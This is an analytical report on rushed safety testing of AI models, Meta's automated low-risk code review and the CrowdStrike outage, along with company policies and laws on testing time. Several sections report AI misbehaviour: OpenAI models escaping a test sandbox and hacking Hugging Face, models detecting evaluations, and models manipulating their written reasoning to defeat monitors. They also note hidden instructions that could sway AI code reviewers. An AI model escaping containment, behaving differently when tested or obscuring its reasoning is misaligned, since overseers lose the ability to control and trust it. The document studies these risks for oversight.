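OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a single week, The Washington Post reported in 2024 (the Sun Journal also carried the story). The evidence for this is relatively strong because the company's critics and its own testing team agree on how long the tests took.

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It then set up a preparedness team and a written procedure for assessing catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use them. OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date, and three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a launch party.

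A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that one week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed on a fallback plan with senior executives, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

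The team also rehearsed for several weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in different cities, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. This removed nearly all the queue time, so the week was almost entirely examination time. But preparation couldn't help the people who had to interpret the results. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the findings and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time. Hurried FDA reviewers had a similar problem when they had to settle a drug's label at the end of a review.

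A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful. She said the company had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work, and she promised more time for testing in future. Employees had expected the model to pass its tests, and no evidence has emerged that the short tests missed a serious danger.

The immediate cause of the hurry was the launch date, which OpenAI's leaders set first, leaving the tests to fit into the remaining time. The FDA's goal dates create similar pressure, but Congress backs those dates, whereas OpenAI could have postponed its own launch at any time. The fallback plan was a sensible way to reduce the pressure because, with a tested version in reserve, the testers could report a problem without forcing the company to cancel the launch.

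William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been describing earlier products. If the Financial Times's sources were right, OpenAI was rushing its testers again less than a year after promising them more time.

### Disputes over the joint safety board

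OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer at the time, had a joint safety board to review new models before release. The Wall Street Journal's 2025 account of Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive describes several disputes over whether products had passed this review. One concerned a test in India in which, according to Windows Central, Microsoft let people use GPT-4 before its release without proper approval from the joint board. An independent member of OpenAI's board of directors learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

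*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the same account, adds that in late 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that the joint board had approved only one.

In 2023, Microsoft had given a different impression of its Indian tests, telling Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020 with earlier models. Those first tests can't have involved GPT-4, which didn't yet exist, but Microsoft could have switched models later. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the Journal's account, that the test may have had lasting effects because its results entered the data used to train later models. If so, even a small trial could affect people who never took part.

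The second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. According to Mowshowitz, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model didn't need the joint board's review, but the head lawyer denied saying so. Murati described such a conversation under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. The jury later found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle whose account is right.

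The former chief technology officer's sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but it is still one side of a dispute. Mowshowitz thinks that leaving GPT-4 Turbo out of the review "was not crazy" in itself and objects mainly to the alleged misstatement about the lawyers. A company can reasonably exempt a modest update to a reviewed model from a second full review, but it should do so under a written rule, so that staff don't have to rely on a colleague's account of what the lawyers said.

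Neither dispute shows how long the joint board would have taken. The people involved may have wanted to avoid a wait, feared a refusal, or thought the rule didn't apply. These are reports of a skipped review, but they are poor evidence that people skipped it because it was slow.

### Late documents and late tests

Google made an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. If it had, only the publication was late, but outsiders still couldn't check the results until many people were already using the model.

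In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It judged the added risk to be minimal. The disclosure came with an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and securing its models. The update also lengthened the interval between routine evaluations from three months to six, partly so that teams wouldn't have to rush them.

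The three-day delay was trivial compared with the other cases, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. Companies that report small breaches of their own rules can look worse than companies that say nothing, so published lapses are a poor guide to which company tests most carefully.

### What outside testers can do in a short time

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, for OpenAI in spring 2025. It said the evaluation was "conducted in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. It expected that it could have got better performance from the models with more effort.

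METR made this complaint on the record, and it has little reason to exaggerate because it depends on OpenAI for early access. The statement also shows that a short test will probably underestimate what a model can do, because testers need time to find the instructions and tools that bring out its full ability. A model that should have caused concern may therefore appear safe. METR also cautioned that testing abilities before release isn't enough by itself to manage the risks, however long the testers have.

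Companies can gain time by releasing a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only with selected partners. The Information reported that OpenAI also gave a small group of partners a limited preview of GPT-5.6 that June. Both companies could learn from real use before a wider release. The Information links this new caution to a tense confrontation between Anthropic and the Trump administration, so political pressure may have influenced the companies as much as their own judgement did.

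### Why thorough tests take longer as models improve

AI models used to answer a question and stop, but now they work as agents for hours at a time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes succeed at research tasks that take them four to eight hours, though more than half of these successes needed at least one human intervention. Testers have to let a model work that long to see how it behaves late in a long task.

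Testing takes much longer when the dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 attempts at a task, testers need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If they can run 1,000 copies at once, the test takes three minutes when each attempt lasts a minute and a full day when each lasts eight hours. The first version of a test often contains mistakes, so testers may have to correct and rerun it several times. Five rounds could fit into an afternoon with one-minute tasks, but would take most of a week with eight-hour tasks. More computing power would help, but each round would still take at least eight hours.

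Testers also need to know whether a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described its test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend.

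Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, although a model can consider that possibility without believing it, and might behave well anyway. Testers could look only at the 4 percent of cases in which the model showed no suspicion, but they would need 75,000 attempts to collect 3,000 of them, and those cases might be unusual in other ways.

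A better approach is to build tests that the model can't easily distinguish from real work, such as a convincing copy of a company's files, messages and software. That takes skilled people a long time, and they may have to do it again when the next model notices different clues. In early 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's report on the model, it showed so many signs of knowing it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment.

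Testers often detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This method is becoming less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Kahn quotes Pachocki as expecting AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If so, safety checks will increasingly determine how fast companies can move, and companies will be more tempted to cut them.

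Better models can also speed up testing by writing test scenarios and reading through the results. A week of testing now could reveal more or less than it did in 2024, depending on whether these tools have improved faster than the models have become harder to test.

### The pause after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. One of the models was still unreleased, so a review that only had to finish before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a danger threshold at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development.

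OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company slowed down after the attack. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let this work resume piece by piece under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account.

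Another reason, besides the attack, was that OpenAI had determined on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its policy. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

Part of that cost comes from monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Because the checks run alongside the work, they add expense but little delay, which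 should make them less tempting to skip than a test that holds up a release.

The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay despite competition, since OpenAI's rivals were still working on their own models. But it came after a public failure that had harmed another company. The attack must have made the risks to OpenAI look larger, which gave it more reason to wait. The case doesn't show that OpenAI would have accepted the same delay because of a warning from its testers.

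OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after deciding that the model might have Critical hacking ability. The company tightened its security in the meantime, so the short delay doesn't prove that it rushed, but outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how much it had fixed. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies share safety standards. He also thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against dangerous AI.

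### Who can report a rushed test

Nearly all these cases concern OpenAI. It may rush its tests more than other companies do, but it has also drawn more press attention, lost more prominent safety staff and faced a lawsuit that put its executives under oath. A company whose employees never talk could cut its tests just as much without anyone outside knowing. The known cases can't show how common short testing is, or which company does it most.

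Even basic facts about safety work can be hard to establish. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Employees may also become less willing to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the way the company handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust", not for raising safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, fear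 among the remaining staff would lead to fewer reports of rushed tests, even if just as many tests were rushed.

Outside assessors could provide a steadier source of information. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for working on site, talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing findings. Assessors who already know OpenAI's systems may also need less time to start on each new model. They could make future disputes about testing time easier to settle by publishing when they received each model, whether OpenAI released that version, and which tests they had to leave out.

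## Sorting code changes by risk to speed review

Risk sorting matches the amount of review to each submission's estimated risk, so that harmless submissions don't have to wait in the same queue as dangerous ones. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, from May 2026, describes how Meta's RADAR system does this for code and why the company wanted it. Over a year, the lines of code in each change merged by a person had risen by 105.9 percent. Changes per developer had risen by 51 percent, and AI agents accounted for more than four fifths of that increase. Together, these increases imply that each developer was producing about three times as much code for colleagues to review. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling, though Meta doesn't give the share.

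### From code freezes to risk scores

RADAR depends on a risk score that Meta first developed to replace code freezes. In a code freeze, a company stops nearly all changes to its software for a few days or weeks, usually because an outage would be especially harmful then or few engineers are available to fix one. Meta froze its code around events such as Black Friday.

Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that engineers objected to the code freezes because they also blocked harmless changes, such as those to internal tools. Meta then asked experts to list the most important parts of the code and restricted only changes to those parts. On past data, the experts' lists would have held back 27.3 percent of changes and caught 38 percent of outages. A statistical model that held back the same number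 of changes would have caught 60.8 percent. The model used facts such as the size of the change and whether the same files had been involved in an earlier outage.

The model also reflected a misleading correlation. Changes with more reviewers and better-tested code were more likely to cause outages, probably because engineers already take extra care over code they know to be dangerous. An engineer who took the risk score literally might have tried to lower it by testing less. Mockus and colleagues therefore chose predictors partly for the behaviour those predictors would encourage.

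A later version uses a language model that reads the code itself. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a statistical model on about 181,000 changes, 305 of which had caused severe faults for users.

| Share of changes held back, riskiest first | Outages caught by the statistical model | Outages caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
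| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model's risk score is good at ranking changes, but severe faults are so rare that nearly every warning is a false alarm. Even among the tenth of changes that the model rated riskiest, fewer than one in 100 had caused an outage. The half that it rated safest still produced 11.5 percent of the outages, or about one outage for every 2,600 changes.

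Engineers also distrust a risk score without reasons. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried highlighting the two blocks of code that had most influenced the model. The highlights covered about a quarter of the changed lines, and 54 percent of the time they included the lines that had caused the outage. They could help a reviewer decide where to start, but a hurried reviewer who read only the highlights would miss the cause almost half the time.

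Meta first tested risk scores on a large scale during a three-day freeze in July 2023, using a model that scored files. Meta held back 26 percent of changes. Authors released about a third of these immediately by choosing a pre-approved reason for an exception. They could also request someone's approval, but they did so for only 1 percent of all changes, and about a quarter of those requests succeeded. Many authors may have had good reasons, but they used the instant exception almost nine times as often as they requested approval. The changes still held back waited three days at most, and Meta had no severe outages.

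That winter, Meta held back only 16 percent of changes. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42 percent more changes went through and there were 52 percent fewer outages. Better sorting probably can't explain the whole improvement. If the experts' lists had governed the earlier freeze, they would have let through about 62 percent of potential outages, while the new model would have let through at least 39 percent. That is a reduction of at most 37 percent, even before counting the additional changes. Programmers may have improved their code after seeing a warning, or Meta's systems may have become more reliable for other reasons.

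Meta (2025) reports that it has since been able to use the score to eliminate major code freezes. During one event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on users.

Amazon's Prime Video has a similar problem with release freezes during live sport, which delay new features and leave a backlog of changes to release afterwards. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues present a model that found 79 percent of the risky changes in a test on past data. They intend it to flag changes for a person to examine, not to block or release anything by itself.

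### How RADAR decides

RADAR gives software more authority, because a change that passes all its checks can go live before a person reviews it, and sometimes without any human review at all.

RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change. Some changes come from scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Once people have approved such a script, RADAR accepts its changes without examining each one. Changes written by AI, however, must each pass individually. Many of these come from RACER, a Meta tool that follows prepared instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as deleting unused code.

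A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reversed or rejected its changes. It must also have produced enough changes to judge. A daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes stops any one runbook from flooding the system. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also excludes any with "test" in the name, so that AI doesn't alter the company's tests without supervision.

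Human authors need a suitable job or a record of more than ten changes in the past year. They must also belong to a team with an on-call rota, so that someone is responsible if the change breaks something.

For all authors, RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to American financial-reporting law and code that needs additional reviews. For human authors, it also excludes unfinished changes, changes a reviewer has already rejected and certain sensitive files.

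The next check is the risk score. By default, a change written by a person must rank among the safest 5 percent. The limit is 20 percent for most AI sources and 50 percent for trusted runbooks. Each organisation inside Meta can set its own limits, and one has relaxed its limit for automated changes so much that the score hardly affects them.

An AI reviewer then checks the code for safe kinds of edit, such as formatting, added documentation or the removal of unused code, and for warning signs, such as bugs, security holes and large structural changes. It accepts the change only if every edit is a safe kind and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign sends the change to a person. Automatic checks, such as the company's software tests, must also give an acceptable result.

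An automated change that passes every check goes live after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can release a passing change immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the change also meets a stricter standard, RADAR does not require this review.

Suppose a trusted runbook deletes a function that no other code uses. The runbook has a clean record and hasn't reached its daily cap, and the function isn't in an excluded area. The deletion scores among the safest half of changes, the AI reviewer identifies it as the removal of unused code, and the tests pass. After the delay, during which an engineer can stop it, the deletion goes into Meta's code without anyone having to review it.

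Suppose an engineer rewrites the way a login system checks passwords. The engineer is eligible, but the change isn't among the safest 5 percent, so it goes to a human reviewer. If it ranks among the riskiest 5 percent, the procedure that Paraspatki and colleagues tested also adds a second reviewer and warns the author against merging too soon. The author can clear the warning by getting the second reviewer's approval or by adding a plan for undoing the change safely, such as putting the new code behind a switch. An author in a hurry can save time by preparing the switch, which also makes a mistake less harmful.

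### What Meta's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling up to 25,000 a day. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

Besides the 35 percent drop in median review time, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100 percent. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer to close than RADAR's, which would make the reduction about 77 percent.

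RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so the safety figures don't show that dropping human review is harmless. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the safer half of changes caused outages at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, and Meta normally had people review both. RADAR often selects from a much smaller group than the safest half, and its AI reviewer then removes more of the doubtful cases. Selection could therefore explain the whole difference in incidents. The safety figures also cover about 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't merge. People probably reviewed and merged many of those changes, so the safety of those changes isn't evidence about automatic approval.

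Meta had experts examine every incident among the changes that RADAR reviewed, and the experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is more relevant than the comparison of rates because it concerns what human review would have added. But the experts worked for the company and were guessing about reviews that never happened. They also had few incidents to examine. Liu and colleagues put the usual outage rate at about two per 1,000 changes, and a fiftieth of that would be only about 20 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed.

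The paper describes most of these limits. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the eligibility rules kept changing during the rollout. Engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and faster review doesn't show that the code will be easy to maintain. Review also teaches engineers about one another's code. Meta thinks that it is losing little of this benefit so far but that the loss could grow as RADAR handles more of the work.

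The evidence is weaker for Meta's decision to relax a risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Meta reports that safety didn't suffer, but its safety figures cover the whole rollout and don't separate the periods before and after the limit moved. Relaxing the limit in this way could gradually turn a faster review process into a way around review. The limit is also relative, so if AI tools made all code riskier and Meta recalculated the ranking on recent changes, half of those changes would still fall within it.

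Taking low-risk changes out of a nearly full queue should greatly shorten the wait for everything else, and reviewers with fewer changes to read should have less reason to approve them blindly. But Meta doesn't report whether the remaining changes got faster or more careful reviews, and those figures would be the most useful for judging whether delay causes bypass.

### Can AI review replace people?

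Earlier evidence on AI-only review looks much less favourable than Meta's. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, projects merged pull requests less often when only AI tools had reviewed them. This doesn't show that the AI missed more faults, because AI tools working alone in that sample only left comments, and somebody still had to decide whether to merge. RADAR's AI reviewer contributes to the decision itself, which makes its mistakes more dangerous.

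Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes, but presents no new experiment. One of his main arguments is that human reviewers approve AI-written code without really checking it, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. On this view, requiring a human reviewer makes the queue grow and adds little protection. The increase in approvals without comment that He and colleagues found at an overloaded company is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove that those reviewers missed anything.

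Agents may not review code well, even if people also review it badly. Monperrus cites some research on AI review, but much of his evidence comes from a test in which agents fix bugs that people have already reported, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. Today's agents are considerably better than the ones in most of these studies, so researchers need to run new tests on hidden faults.

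Monperrus considers the objection that an AI model may overlook the same kinds of mistake it makes when writing code. He suggests using several independent reviewers that must agree, and specialised models for security. An attacker could also hide instructions in a change to make the AI reviewer approve it, and he acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. RADAR excludes open-source code, which should reduce the danger because strangers can often submit changes to open-source projects.

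His proposal is closer to RADAR than its title suggests, since he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. They differ mainly in the default: Meta normally lets a person's change skip prior human review only if it ranks among the safest 5 percent, whereas Monperrus would require a special reason to involve a human at all. Meta's results can't settle this disagreement because they don't show how AI review would perform on ordinary changes, which fall between the safest 5 percent and the high-risk ones.

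### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). The update had gone through an expedited review process.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updating it. New versions went through automated and manual tests and were then released in stages, to CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour took a shorter route so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to attackers. A program called the Content Validator checked these files, and the company then sent them out without a staged release.

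CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake in a version of Falcon released that February. A new feature was supposed to compare 21 pieces of information with the patterns in these files, but the software supplied only 20. Neither the tests nor the first four files that used the feature revealed the mistake, because they accepted any value for the 21st piece. One of the files released on 19 July required a specific value, and the validator passed it because the validator was also designed for 21 pieces. Falcon then tried to read a 21st piece that didn't exist, and because part of Falcon runs at the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

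CrowdStrike had trusted the file partly because the validator had passed it and the earlier files had worked. But those files had never used the faulty part of the software, so their success was no evidence that this part worked. RADAR's 60-day record has the same limitation, because a runbook that has safely deleted unused code for two months may still fail the first time it is applied to an unusual piece of code.

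Nobody seems to have evaded a review or ignored a warning. CrowdStrike had good reason to design a fast lane, since customers are exposed while they wait for protection against a new attack. But the lane admitted files by type, whether or not they were urgent. The file that caused the crash was part of regular operations and collected data about possible new attack methods, so it could probably have waited a few hours.

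A staged release would have limited the harm even if every earlier check had failed. The fault crashed computers soon after they received the file, so releasing it to a small group first would probably have revealed the problem before most customers were affected. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages, with monitoring before each wider group gets them. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the files, and hired two outside companies to review its code.

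### Making a fast lane safe

Any sorting rule should consider what a change could do if it went wrong. CrowdStrike stressed that its file contained configuration data and "is not code", but the file still crashed whole computers. Configuration changes are also a large source of outages at Meta, which began with risk scores for code and was still developing models for configuration in 2025. The trial by Paraspatki and colleagues excluded configuration changes. If a company sorts only its code changes, an engineer in a hurry may find that a risky change gets through faster as a configuration change.

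Authors can also learn to lower a change's risk score without making the change safer. Meta's review page shows an author why a change looks risky and suggests remedies, such as a fuller description of how the author tested it. Conscientious authors will respond by doing more testing, but an impatient one might just write a longer description. Meta could check for this by comparing the outage rates of changes whose scores fell after a warning with those of changes that had low scores from the start.

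Staged release works best at catching faults that appear quickly and visibly, like CrowdStrike's. A security hole may go unnoticed until every user has it. The first group also needs to include enough different kinds of computer, or a fault may appear only later. Like the phased release of apps, a staged release delays an update for most users, but some get it immediately and reviewers spend no extra time on it.

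Rollback, the ability to undo a release, limits harm only if undoing the change also repairs the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but that didn't restore the computers that had already crashed. About 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release. Rollback can't recover stolen data either. A change whose effects would be permanent should therefore get a full review before release, even if its risk score is low.

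Deferred review has the same weakness in software as in drug approval, because an author whose change is already live has little reason to chase a reviewer. Meta doesn't report how many of RADAR's deferred reviews were completed, or what reviewers found. If most were late or careless, RADAR would have replaced slow review of those changes with review in name only.

Random audits would give a better idea of what RADAR lets through. Meta could send half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and count incidents in both groups. But if incidents are as rare as Meta's figures suggest, detecting even a doubling of the incident rate would take more than a million changes, and having people review half of them would bring back the queue that RADAR was built to reduce.

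Auditing 1 percent of approvals would take much less work. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 changes a day and its approval rate of about 60 percent, this would mean 150 human reviews a day, or 9,000 in 60 days. If reviewers found no serious faults in those 9,000, the rate of serious faults they can detect would probably be below one in 3,000. The reviewers shouldn't know that RADAR has already approved the changes, or they may check less carefully. If they find serious faults, someone needs the authority to tighten the limits, even if that makes the queue longer. Meta can already pause automation for a use that triggers incidents, and audits would let it act before an incident happens.

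## Rules that set aside time for testing AI models

The safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't set a minimum number of days for testing a model before release. California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act don't set one either. These policies and laws mainly cover what a company must assess and who decides whether the results are good enough, so a company could give its testers a week and still comply.

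### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires staff to test each new frontier model before release and judge whether it has reached a High or Critical level of ability in areas such as biology and hacking. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

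OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no timetable for testing, so if the testers ask for another week, OpenAI's leaders can postpone the launch or decide that they already have enough evidence. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 version is clearly better than the one before, but criticizes it for not stating how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. This omission affects testing time because testers usually need longer to become more certain.

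Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, sets critical levels of ability for AI models. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the case for the model's safety before releasing it. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews large-scale use inside the company.

The deadlines in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, are for publishing reports. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing anything. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish that analysis. Anthropic can therefore use the model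 internally before outsiders see the analysis.

Outside review can also come after the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and any plans that depend on it. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic intends to work towards completing the outside review before the board's review.

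The policy requires outside review if the trust asks for it, or if a report both covers models that can dramatically accelerate AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

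The two Anthropic executives who want to proceed also judge whether the assessment is adequate, so the company has little need for an exception clause. The board can also amend the policy after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

One of the July changes could reduce hurried work by letting a report describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so staff don't have to add last-minute developments. The FDA's reviewers had no similar allowance when they were finishing drug labels just before a goal date. But a report can now be a month out of date when it appears, which is a long time in AI.

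### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

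The clause is probably still in effect. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it was still applying the framework's Critical level in August, though it did not address the clause itself either time.

The argument for letting OpenAI loosen its safeguards when a competitor has none is that safeguards on one model achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available without them. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon will use the unprotected model. If OpenAI kept strict safeguards, it might lose customers to the careless competitor without making anyone much safer.

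But a second dangerous model can still add to the harm, for example by being cheaper or better at one step of the work. OpenAI would also be deciding for itself whether the clause applied, while under commercial pressure. The promise to stay more protective than the rival means little if the rival has almost no protection. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lower standards across the industry.

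The clause covers safeguards, not testing time, but it could still shorten the wait before release because safeguards take time to build and check.

Anthropic has also made some of its promises depend on its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

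Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. In a close race against careless rivals, when a company loses most by waiting, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve.

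### Laws and voluntary agreements

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to carry them out. A company can break these laws by failing to test or report, but neither specifies how long a test must last.

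The laws may still affect what companies test. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. Harmful manipulation is one of four kinds of risk that it sorts into tiers, though OpenAI had announced a year earlier that it would stop assessing manipulation before release. If the tiers lead to tests before release, regulation will have restored some of the work OpenAI had cut.

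On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies in the accord have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors are supposed to apply are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are for setting up oversight and don't reserve time for testing any particular model.

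The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is even looser. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't.

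### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a rule that would set aside a fixed number of days for testing. He asks Congress for a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

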